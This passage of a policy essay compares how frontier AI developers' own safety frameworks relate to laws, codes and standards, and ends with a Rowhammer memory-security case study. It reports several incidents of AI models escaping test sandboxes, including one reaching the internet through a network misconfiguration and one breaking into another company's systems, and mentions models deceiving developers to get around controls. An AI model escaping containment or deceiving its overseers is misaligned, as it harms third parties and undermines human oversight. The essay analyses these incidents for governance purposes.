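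The policy replaces the pledge with commitments that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its rivals at that level have strong safety measures, it will delay as needed to match them. Neither commitment applies if a careless rival is close behind, which is when Anthropic expects the pressure to be worst. Both apply only to models that can automate AI research, so a model that could help with a new biological weapon but not with research would not trigger them. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

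Whether a pause by one company is pointless depends on the danger. If a rival already sells a model that would help a weapon-maker just as much, withholding Anthropic's model protects few people, because the weapon-maker can use the rival's. But if the danger is that a model sabotages the company that built it, a careless rival doesn't make Anthropic's own model any safer and adds a second danger. Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is therefore much stronger for misuse than for loss of control, yet its new policy applies the same reasoning to both.

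GovAI, an AI policy research group, responded in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. It valued the new reports but noted that they still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. That worry seems justified, since OpenAI's framework already allows it to lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

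GovAI is right about honesty, but a promise to pause matters most when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its promise before then. The board approved the change, and the customers, employees and officials who had relied on the promise had no vote. The company published the new text and its reasons, which some companies would not have done.

Smaller changes to the policy raise the same difficulty, because the company that has to meet the requirements also decides whether to relax them. On its page of past versions, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The next version allowed six months, because staff had been rushing tests that needed more care. In May 2025, the month it first switched on the ASL-3 protections, the company stopped requiring them to withstand sophisticated insiders. It explained that the dangers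 at that level came mainly from large numbers of users, not from a few employees who might steal a model. Both explanations are plausible, and a good standards committee might have accepted them.

### Models that escaped their tests

Frameworks deal mostly with what users might do with a model after its release, but in 2026 the more immediate trouble came from tests inside the companies. That summer, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes the break-in as one of several incidents in which models from leading developers escaped their test environments.

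Developers test models in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment meant to contain whatever a model does. ISO's AI committee had set no common rule for how secure a sandbox must be. Its planned document on red teaming was an obvious place for one, but had no draft by June 2026. OpenAI's framework mentioned the danger that a model with advanced hacking skills could get around a sandbox. It required protections against a model acting on its own to be in place before "large-scale internal deployment", a phrase that doesn't clearly include testing.

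Afterwards, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation and monitoring. According to Constantin, the new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, states that the company no longer relies on sandboxes alone and has removed live internet access from the environments in which it trains its most advanced models. The company also asks for a safety case during training.

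These changes didn't prevent another escape. On 20 September, a model in training used a mistake in the network settings to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's statement. The report also describes a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

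Isolation would be a promising subject for a shared standard. The experts on a committee would only have to agree that a test shouldn't reach computers whose owners haven't agreed to take part, even if they disagreed about how dangerous a model is. Engineers have long experience of closing off networks and can check the result. An outsider with a stopwatch could test a performance requirement such as a limit of 35 seconds, or some better figure. Developers also have less reason to prevent the harm because it fell on another company.

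The September escape shows why such a rule may not be enough. OpenAI had already decided to isolate the model but made a mistake in doing so. A standard that only required isolation would have changed nothing, but one that required an independent team to attack the sandbox before each major test might have exposed the fault. A common requirement would also help companies that already take care, because a developer that pays 20% more for monitoring would no longer be at a cost disadvantage to rivals that may not.

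### Should developers keep their measures to themselves?

Developers can act much faster than standards committees. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, while ISO/IEC 42001 took more than three years. If a committee had started work on a standard for classifiers when Anthropic deployed its own, it would probably still be defining the scope, and models would have lacked that protection if developers had waited.

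Developers also know things that a committee doesn't. Using a linear probe requires access to the model's internal activity, and designing one requires understanding that activity. An outside group that prescribed a technique in 2025 might have required separate checks on questions and answers, the design that Perez and Sharma improved on a year later.

Security is a good reason to withhold only some details of a safety measure. An attacker who had the training examples could look for subjects they don't cover, and makers of memory chips have also kept some of their protections secret. But this reason doesn't apply to a failure rate or the number of hours testers spent. Withholding those figures does more to shield a company from comparison than to protect the public from attacks.

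Objections to private measures are more about how companies judge and change them than about the measures themselves, such as filters. Anthropic's chief executive gives final approval to both the assessment of a model's risks and the plans for its release. Even if he is sincere, he may find it easier to believe evidence that lets the company go ahead. Employees can object, and Anthropic shares its full reports with at least 200 of them and promises not to punish those who report violations. But employees can't offer customers a comparison with another company's model.

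A company can also reverse its own rules as quickly as it wrote them. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework's categories. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported this to mean that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI reasoned that the danger didn't fit its definition of severe harm and needed solutions across society, and it kept other rules against political manipulation. But "harmful manipulation" is a heading in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties.

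On balance, developers should keep designing their own filters, because nobody else could do it as well or as soon. They have a much weaker claim to be the only ones who test the filters and decide what result is good enough. They would lose little secrecy by sharing those tasks, but they would lose some control over when they release a product, which is probably harder to give up.

Anthropic hoped from the start that policies like its own would become voluntary industry standards or inform laws, and California, New York and the EU have begun to require safety frameworks. So far, the companies have copied one another's format much more than their thresholds, which each company still sets for itself. OpenAI, for example, based its capabilities and safeguards reports partly on Anthropic's.

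## How developers' rules enter law or take its place

Many AI developers publish a model card with each new model, describing how they trained it and what safety measures it has. They began doing this before any law required it. California now requires developers of the most powerful models to publish some of the same information when they release one. They can comply by including it in the model cards they would have published anyway.

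Gupta (2024), in *Industry AI “Standards” May Be a Good Band-Aid*, gives an older example. Social media companies voluntarily set up complaint procedures for their users, and India and the EU later made such procedures compulsory. He also shows that voluntary practices can be unreliable. Meta disclosed what data it used to train the first version of its Llama model, but by April 2024 it hadn't done so for the second.

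A company's practice can gain authority through a statute, but an industry body may also publish it, or a regulator may write it into a code. It can also remain a promise, which may then take the place of a law.

### Industry bodies and government institutes

An industry body can turn a method into a shared specification without winning votes from dozens of countries. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe, Arm, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic led at first, did this for records of a picture's origin and edits. Google joined later, and Gupta reports that the BBC has used the format to tell readers how it verified an image. Companies had the usual commercial reason to agree on a compatible format, but that reason doesn't apply to a shared pass mark for filters.

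The Frontier Model Forum works on this harder kind of problem. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It can bring its members' engineers together, help them share information about threats and publish what they agree on. But it is a voluntary association, so it can't fine members or make them change a filter.

A government institute is more independent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, replaced the American AI Safety Institute in 2025. By May 2026 it had begun making voluntary agreements with developers to test their models for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. This is a step towards a public laboratory that tests every developer's filter in the same way, but a developer that expects a bad result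 can decline to take part.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that AI safety institutes should bring safety practice into international standards. The institutes have their own technical experts, already cooperate with one another, and can consult industry while representing the public. ISO and IEC are slower, typically revise a standard only every five years, and charge for most of their documents. The paper acknowledges that the institutes had done little of this work by 2024.

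The paper considers three groups of countries, which could work in parallel:

| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, including the US, the EU and Japan | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for advanced models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
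| A worldwide group like ISO and IEC's AI committee | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for studying how models work |

The paper assigns the setting of safety thresholds to the group it rates lowest for legitimacy, on the grounds that like-minded countries can agree on how much risk to accept. But a threshold also affects people in countries that had no part in choosing it, and legitimacy matters most for this kind of decision. Agreement may also be harder to reach now, since the EU has imposed binding duties on developers while the White House has relied on a voluntary accord.

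### A European code between policy and standard

The EU has brought company practice into regulation without waiting for a harmonised standard. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of harm on a very large scale. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how they can do so. The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to write it, and developers, researchers and civil society groups commented on the drafts.

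The code's safety chapter requires each signatory to have a Safety and Security Framework, a document much like the frontier safety frameworks that developers had been publishing since 2023. The code added some outside supervision by requiring signatories to give the AI Office their framework and a report on each model, and to tell it about serious incidents. It also lists harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories must assess. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its voluntary framework but covers the subject in the one it wrote to meet its legal duties, so the regulator seems to have changed the company's rules in this case.

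Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the EU AI Act, but it must show in some other way that it does.

The code has less legal force than a harmonised standard. A developer can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a standard is available, but only a standard gives a presumption of conformity.

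Signing also leaves a company with much to interpret. The code's Commitment 8 names four responsibilities for systemic risk within a company: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. At the developer with the filter, the head of product might own the risk of misuse, a safety team might monitor it, internal auditors might provide assurance, and the board might oversee them all. But the company would still have to decide how independent the safety team should be from the head of product, who wants to release the model on time.

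In October 2026, fifteen months after the code appeared, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report devoted to this one commitment. It analyses the commitment's wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and provides a detailed checklist. The part that names the four responsibilities needed the most clarification. Another part, which requires companies to promote a "healthy risk culture", is even harder for an outsider to check. Assigning responsibilities ought to be among the easier things to write down, so the provisions on how much risk is acceptable will probably need at least as much explanation.

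### What California and New York require

California's lawmakers acknowledged that SB 53, the state's law on the most advanced models, drew on developers' own practices. In the findings at the start of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the lawmakers described published safety frameworks as an "industry best practice" that the major developers had already established voluntarily. They added that some companies' reporting was not consistent or sufficient, and that the public needed mandatory reports.

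The law covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessments, cybersecurity and the risks of using its own models internally. The company must also describe how it incorporates official standards and industry best practices. A Frontier Model Forum report would be an obvious source for companies to cite, so the Forum may influence how they comply, although the law doesn't mention it.

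But the law lets each company set its own thresholds. Suppose one developer's framework allows one successful attack in a thousand and a rival's allows one in a hundred. If each developer's filter lets through one attack in 500, only the first developer has broken the law, even though the filters are equally good. The first developer could also loosen its threshold for the next model, provided it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

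A company therefore takes less legal risk by making a vague promise than a strict one. In February 2026, soon after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. It gave other reasons, and the timing alone doesn't show that the law played a part, but a company's lawyers would have an obvious reason to recommend the change.

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. For a company just above the revenue limit, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue. An earlier version of the bill had a maximum of $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. Lawmakers also made companies' assessments of their internal models confidential and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

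All these changes favour developers, but that doesn't prove that developers obtained them. Lawmakers also had reason to fear a veto, since the governor had rejected a more demanding bill, SB 1047, the year before. Showing that developers influenced lawmakers would take better evidence, such as a company's letter requesting a change that lawmakers then made.

Under the narrower definition of an incident, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. If a model breaks into another company's computers and nobody is hurt, as apparently happened at Hugging Face, its developer doesn't have to report the break-in as a loss of control. The developer may still have to report it for another reason, for example if the model deceived the developer to get around its controls and so made a catastrophe materially more likely. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't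 count.

New York soon followed California's text. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on changes with the legislature. She objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). As amended, the act requires frameworks and transparency reports identical to those California requires, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

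New York may have dropped the RAISE Act's strongest outside check, an annual independent audit, before the law was final. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) described a law that would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the results. The law firm Wiley lists no such audit in its summary of the final law, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

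New York's law is stricter in other ways. From January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California, and fines for repeated violations can reach $3 million. A new office in the state's financial regulator can also add reporting requirements without new legislation. This power could be more useful than the larger fines. For example, the office might require every developer to report how often attacks get past its filters, and it might specify how to count them.

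Illinois went further on outside checks with SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028.

### Did the companies write the law?

Critics of these laws can trace them back to company policy. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, other developers copied the format, and California then made it compulsory and credited the companies with inventing it. New York adopted California's wording. In June 2026 two members of Congress released a draft federal law with similar duties. According to Hendrix (2026) in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, analysts at the law firm DLA Piper thought these duties appeared to draw on the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

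Lawmakers can reasonably reply that they needed something workable to start from. In early 2023 no legislature could have said what a good frontier safety framework should contain, because no developer had published one. If lawmakers had invented their own format, they might have required tests that nobody could carry out. Gupta also argues that company practices, though insufficient on their own, can help governments write enforceable rules.

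The laws also go beyond what companies had promised voluntarily. California forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made reasonably and in good faith. It also legally protects employees who work on serious risks and report a specific and substantial danger, a protection that companies can't withdraw as they could their own promises not to punish such employees.

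This reply justifies borrowing the format but not letting the companies set every threshold. Lawmakers could have kept the ten subjects and required developers to publish results from a common test, without deciding which result was good enough. They may not have done so because no agreed test existed. That explanation is reasonable, but it would mean the committees' slow progress has weakened the law too.

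A future standard may also have to fit the format that companies chose. If a committee finds that another kind of document would work better, developers can object that they have built their procedures around frameworks that three states already accept. Company practice would then have set part of the standard's content in advance, without any lobbying. The public record firmly establishes only that companies supplied the format. Their influence on the fines, the audits and the definition of an incident is still an inference.

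### One page signed at the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

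The one-page accord describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and make sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator also assesses it. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both and ensures that someone fixes the problems they find.

This would add a regular outside check to frameworks that mostly leave such checks to the developer's discretion. But the accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies will instead meet to set standards and best practices themselves. Until they do, an auditor can check a filter only against the target its developer set.

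The accord has no legal force. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding". It could still have an indirect legal effect, because voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). A developer sued for negligence, for example, might have to explain why it had no outside auditor when its competitors did.

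The signatories have since accepted some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they met administration officials on 3 December 2026 and agreed to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month. They also committed to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committees meet by then.

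These dates make the accord easier to check, since a company either has an auditor on 31 December or it doesn't. Oddly, the auditors may arrive a month before the minimum standards are due. Companies could use that month to get the auditors' advice on the standards, but an auditor who helps write a standard is less independent when judging whether the company meets it.

People close to the accord disagree about whether it should take the place of a law. Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as an achievement in itself and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The accord's text supports Amodei's reading a little better, because it allows the measures to become laws or regulations later.

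The administration had considered a much stronger measure in the spring. National Law Review described reports of a possible system in which some advanced models would need government clearance before release, and Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared the idea to the government's review of new drugs. Four months later, the companies got a voluntary accord. The accord may have replaced a clearance system, or the administration may have abandoned the idea for other reasons.

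The accord has not yet ended the campaign for a law. In November 2026, voters gave the Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress, and more than half told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres were a major factor in their vote. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also reports that a group of business leaders called for mandatory incident reporting and government power to halt the use of models that pose catastrophic risks.

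### One national law or many state laws

Some developers also want a law, and OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September 2026. Such a call can be hard to interpret because a national law may add to state laws or, under the American doctrine of federal pre-emption, override them. A company that supports a national law may want stronger rules everywhere, or one weak law in place of several strict ones. Policy analysts said in May that major technology firms were increasingly lobbying for federal standards that would override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

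Congress has been reluctant to override state AI laws without a federal replacement. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 the administration issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband funding. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to legislate that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", as the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reports.

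None of these steps is a statute, and Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. But pressure can work without that authority. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC said the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been the reason for the change.

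A June 2026 discussion draft from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop AI models for three years. In return, large developers would have had to follow published frameworks, hire licensed independent auditors every six months, and give them full access to records, staff and systems. The draft would also have put NIST's AI centre in charge of oversight, with $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

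| Instrument | Who sets the substance | Who checks | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The developer, within the code's commitments | The Commission's AI Office | None for breaking the code alone; fines for breaking the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, on ten subjects listed in the law | The Attorney General, with some reports going to the state's emergency office | Up to $1 million per violation |
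| New York's RAISE Act | The developer; a state office can add reporting duties | The state office and the Attorney General | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Federal draft of June 2026 | The developer, in a published framework | Licensed auditors, overseen by NIST's AI centre | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| White House accord | Each company; signatories also write best practices together | An internal team, an auditor the company hires, and a board committee | None in law |

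The federal draft had by far the strongest checks. A violation that lasted 30 days could cost a developer up to $30 million, but the limit in California would be $1 million if a court treated it as a single violation. In all five cases, the developer would still choose most of its own thresholds. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, opposed the freeze because new dangers could appear while the states were unable to act. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

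On the same panel, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued for one national standard. He said one law might require a company to verify its users' ages while another restricts its use of the personal information needed to do that. His group also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from the faster spread of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions.

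Schruers's example describes a real conflict, but the laws on advanced models conflict far less often. California and New York require identical frameworks, and a developer that reports every serious incident within 72 hours will usually meet California's 15-day limit as well. The argument for overriding state laws weakens as states copy one another more closely, but it would grow stronger if several states set different pass marks or required different tests for the same filter.

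Obernolte and Trahan later split their draft into separate bills. The one on advanced models, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed a federal minimum instead, which would displace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by the beginning of December and that she may go ahead without him.

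A federal minimum would let states keep experimenting and stop developers from escaping stricter state rules by supporting a weak national law. But someone would have to decide which law is more protective. A state might require developers to publish their filters' failure rates without requiring an audit, while the federal law required an audit but let developers keep the rates confidential. Unless Congress wrote a clear test for comparing the two, a developer could ask a court to strike down the state's requirement as weaker.

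## Memory chips, where secret fixes came before a shared standard

The laws on frontier safety frameworks are too new to show whether companies' private measures lead to a common standard or prevent one. Memory chips have a longer history. Chipmakers sold memory with secret protections against a security flaw called Rowhammer for about ten years before JEDEC, the industry body that writes memory standards, published a shared protection that counts every access.

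### How reading memory can change it

A computer's working memory stores each bit as a small electrical charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. The charge leaks away, so the computer refreshes every row about every 64 milliseconds. To read a row, the computer first has to switch it on, which makes the cells in neighboring rows leak faster. If a program makes the computer do this often enough between two refreshes, a cell in a neighboring row can lose so much charge that its bit flips from 1 to 0, or from 0 to 1.

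This is a security problem because the neighbouring row may belong to somebody else. Cloud companies run many customers' programs on the same machine and rely on the hardware to keep them apart. An attacker who flips the right bit in a row he isn't allowed to change may be able to take over the whole machine.

In *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014) tested 129 memory modules (the small boards that hold the chips) from three major makers and produced errors in 110, including every module made in 2012 or 2013. In the most sensitive module, 139,000 accesses to a row were enough to cause an error. They also caused errors on ordinary Intel and AMD machines with a short program that needed no special privileges.

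The industry already knew about the flaw. Intel had filed patent applications on "row hammer" in 2012, and its staff had seen failures that year, according to *Rowhammer*, an article on Intel's website (Cojocar and Leong, 2026).

### A protection that anyone can check

Kim and colleagues compared seven remedies. Refreshing all the rows more often would have worked, but for one of their modules, the refreshes would have taken up between 11% and 35% of the memory's time. Counting the accesses to each row would have shown which neighbouring rows were at risk, but they thought counters for millions of rows would be too expensive.

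The remedy they preferred needs no counting. The memory controller, the part of a processor that sends commands to the memory, makes a random choice each time it closes a row. With a small probability *p*, it refreshes one of the two neighbouring rows, chosen at random, so a given neighbour gets a refresh with probability *p*/2. If a bit flips after *N* accesses, the attack succeeds only if the neighbour gets no refresh during any of them. The chance of that is:

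(1 − *p*/2)ᴺ

With *p* at 0.001 and *N* at 100,000, this is about e⁻⁵⁰, or 2 in 10²². Even if an attacker kept trying for a year, the chance of an error would be about one in ten trillion, whereas more than 1% of hard disks fail every year. In simulations with *p* set five times higher to allow for irregular chip layouts, the method slowed programs by only 0.2% on average.

The protection doesn't depend on secrecy, because an attacker who knows the formula and the value of *p* still can't predict which accesses will trigger a refresh. It weakens as makers pack cells closer together, which lowers *N*. The exponent is roughly −*pN*/2, so if *N* halves, *p* must double to give the same protection.

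| Accesses needed to flip a bit (*N*) | Chance of no refresh if *p* is 1 in 1,000 | *p* needed for a chance of about e⁻⁵⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 in 10²² | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50,000 | 1 in 70 billion | 1 in 500 |
| 10,000 | 0.7% | 1 in 100 |
| 7,000 | 3% | 1 in 70 |

At 0.7%, an attacker making one attempt per 64-millisecond cycle would succeed within about ten seconds on average. A setting that was extremely safe in 2014 would therefore be nearly useless on a chip ten times as sensitive.

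Chips have become even more sensitive than that. *Memory Band-Aid*, a paper by Fiedler, Juffinger and colleagues for a 2026 security conference, put the lowest known *N* at about 7,000 in 2025. The comparison with 139,000 is rough because the measurements come from different types of memory and different tests. But *The Price of Secrecy*, by Microsoft researchers Saroiu, Wolman and Cojocar, found the same trend across three manufacturing generations of one type. It reports that the first errors appeared at counts of 25,000 to 33,000 in the oldest generation and 6,000 to 13,000 in the newest. The researchers tested only one module per maker and generation, but the count fell for all three makers.

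The random method only works if the controller knows which rows are physically next to each other. That is awkward because memory makers number their rows in their own ways and replace faulty rows with spares elsewhere on the chip. Kim and colleagues asked the makers to disclose these layouts, and suggested storing them on a small chip that every module already carries. The makers have so far declined to publish the layouts, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *DRAM's Whac‑A‑Mole Security Crisis*.

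### Modules that claimed an unlimited tolerance

The makers instead built a protection called Target Row Refresh into the memory chips. The chip's circuits detect rows with suspiciously heavy use and refresh their neighbours. This let the makers protect rows without revealing the layout, but each maker used its own design and kept it secret. *Stop! Hammer Time* (Loughlin, Saroiu and colleagues, 2021) cites a Samsung investor presentation and a Micron data sheet from 2014 for claims that such defences prevented all Rowhammer attacks.

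JEDEC's existing standard gave makers a place to record how many activations a row could withstand. They could enter a number, "untested" or "unlimited", and entering "unlimited" amounted to claiming that the module had no Rowhammer problem. In *TRRespass*, Frigo, Vannacci and colleagues (2020) checked this entry on 42 modules of DDR4, the fourth generation of a common type of memory, and found that 40 were marked "unlimited".

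The entry has the same weakness as any clause that lets the supplier set the value. A buyer who compared the 40 modules by this entry would have found them equally good, but would have had no test he could repeat to check the supplier's wording.

The makers' assurances may also have weakened other defences. Intel had built a protection into the memory controllers of some server processors. Frigo and colleagues found that protections of this kind were mostly dormant in modern DDR4 systems, and they presume this was because the makers' claims had made them seem unnecessary. They don't document any company's decision to switch one off, and Cojocar and Leong describe Intel's version as deployed "at scale", so it may have stayed active in servers. But if their explanation is right, a secret fix displaced a defence that another company could have kept running as a second layer.

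### What independent testers found

Frigo and colleagues first tried the attacks that were already public. None flipped a bit in any of the 42 modules, so Target Row Refresh stopped the attacks its designers knew about. The team then studied how some of the chips selected rows to protect, and wrote a program that searched for access patterns that got past the protection. It flipped bits in 13 modules, including some from each of the three major makers, which together held about 95% of the market. Eleven of the 13 had reported "unlimited". A simpler version of the program flipped bits in 5 of 13 mobile phones.

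The team warned that the other 29 modules weren't necessarily safe, because it had searched only a small part of each one for a little over six hours. Two years later, Jattke, van der Veen and colleagues reported in *BLACKSMITH* bit flips on all 40 DDR4 devices they tested.

The conference poster on that work concluded that the industry was "perhaps in a worse situation" than when Rowhammer was first discovered. That is hard to judge, because the attacks had improved along with the defences, and the simple program from 2014 would no longer have worked on these modules. But the situation was worse in at least one respect, because buyers had by then spent years hearing that the problem was solved.

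DDR5, the next generation, came with an improved version of Target Row Refresh. In 2025, researchers from Google and ETH Zurich bypassed it with an attack called Phoenix. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes Phoenix as the first Rowhammer attack to gain higher privileges on a standard desktop computer with DDR5 memory. The memory all came from SK Hynix, so the result doesn't establish that other makers' DDR5 is equally exposed. Google also doesn't give the number of modules.

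Secrecy did make these attacks harder. Google writes that an attacker must understand the particular memory system in depth, and someone without a laboratory may give up. But each protection worked only until skilled people studied it, and meanwhile the secrecy also kept customers from finding the weakness.

### From guidance to a counter for every row

JEDEC's guidance was more cautious than the makers' advertising. *SYSTEM LEVEL ROWHAMMER MITIGATION* (JEP301-1, 2021) calls Rowhammer "a fundamental DRAM issue", using the technical name for this kind of memory. It deals partly with Refresh Management, a shared command that the memory controller sends after heavy activity in one section of memory. The command gives the chip extra time to refresh rows that may be at risk. JEDEC acknowledged that it "cannot eliminate vulnerability to all possible forms of attacks".

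The same guidance recommended that companies share their test patterns and tools because security was "not an arena for competitive advantage". It also advised buyers to give suppliers clear figures for acceptable error rates. But these were only recommendations, and a chipmaker could ignore them and still sell its chips.

A companion document, JEP300-1, comes closest to a collective reply from the memory makers. In its summary, JEDEC wrote that the makers' design and manufacturing choices prevent bit flips in ordinary use. It added that protection on the chip, "coupled with proper external support", can effectively protect data during deliberate attacks, and recommended Refresh Management as the first option. It is fair to distinguish ordinary use from attack, since a chip can be reliable for people who aren't trying to break it. But the summary gives no test results. Its claim is also weaker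 than "unlimited", because the chip now needs external support, and a customer can't easily judge how much support is enough without knowing what the chip does by itself.

In April 2024, JEDEC added Per-Row Activation Counting to the DDR5 standard. A chip with this feature counts how often the computer activates each row. When a count gets too high, the chip signals the system to pause traffic and allow time for protective measures. The chip no longer has to guess which rows to watch, the weakness that Frigo and colleagues had exploited. The feature resembles an idea that Kim and colleagues had considered too expensive ten years earlier.

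The chair of JEDEC's memory committee, Christopher Cox, called the feature "a comprehensive solution to help ensure DRAM data integrity". *JEDEC Extends DDR5 Memory Specification to 8800 MT/s, Adds Anti-Rowhammer Features* (Shilov, 2024) points out that the announcement never used the word Rowhammer, and that the feature closely resembled one in a recent Intel patent application. Google writes that it worked with JEDEC and outside researchers to define the feature, so other companies had a chance to change it even if Intel supplied the original idea.

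| Protection | What detects the danger | What chooses the rows to refresh | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random refresh, proposed in 2014 | Nothing; it works by chance | The memory controller | The formula, if they know *N* and the layout |
| Target Row Refresh | The memory chip | The memory chip | Very little without taking the design apart |
| Refresh Management | The memory controller, for a whole section | The memory chip | The commands, but not the chip's choice of rows |
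| Per-Row Activation Counting | The memory chip, for each row | The memory chip | The counters, if the maker includes the test mode |

### Why it took ten years

Technical uncertainty explains part of the delay. In 2014, nobody knew how quickly chips would become more sensitive. Researchers later found a related flaw, Rowpress, in which one long access causes the damage instead of many short ones. A committee that set its requirements early might have chosen the wrong ones.

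But Kim and colleagues had offered a protection that slowed computers only slightly, and the industry could have used it while it learned more. At today's *N* of 7,000, *p* would have to be about 14 times its 2014 value. If the slowdown grew in proportion, which is only a rough guide, it would rise from 0.2% to about 3% on average. Fiedler and colleagues warn that the overhead could be high on very sensitive chips. The method might not have worked indefinitely, but it could have protected computers for several years.

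Secrecy about chip layouts was a more direct obstacle, because the controller can't refresh a row's neighbours without information about where they are. Saroiu and colleagues write that makers keep layouts secret because they believe disclosure would reveal valuable designs to competitors, and because they worry that customers would use the details to argue that one maker's chips are better than another's.

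The Microsoft researchers reject both reasons. They argue convincingly that rivals can already uncover a layout with a testing device that costs several thousand dollars. They answer the second worry by saying that customers don't choose memory by such details. This is less convincing, because they also suggest that buyers might prefer an open maker. A maker whose chips are easier to disturb has good reason to fear the comparison, but buyers have no reason to accept this commercial motive for secrecy.

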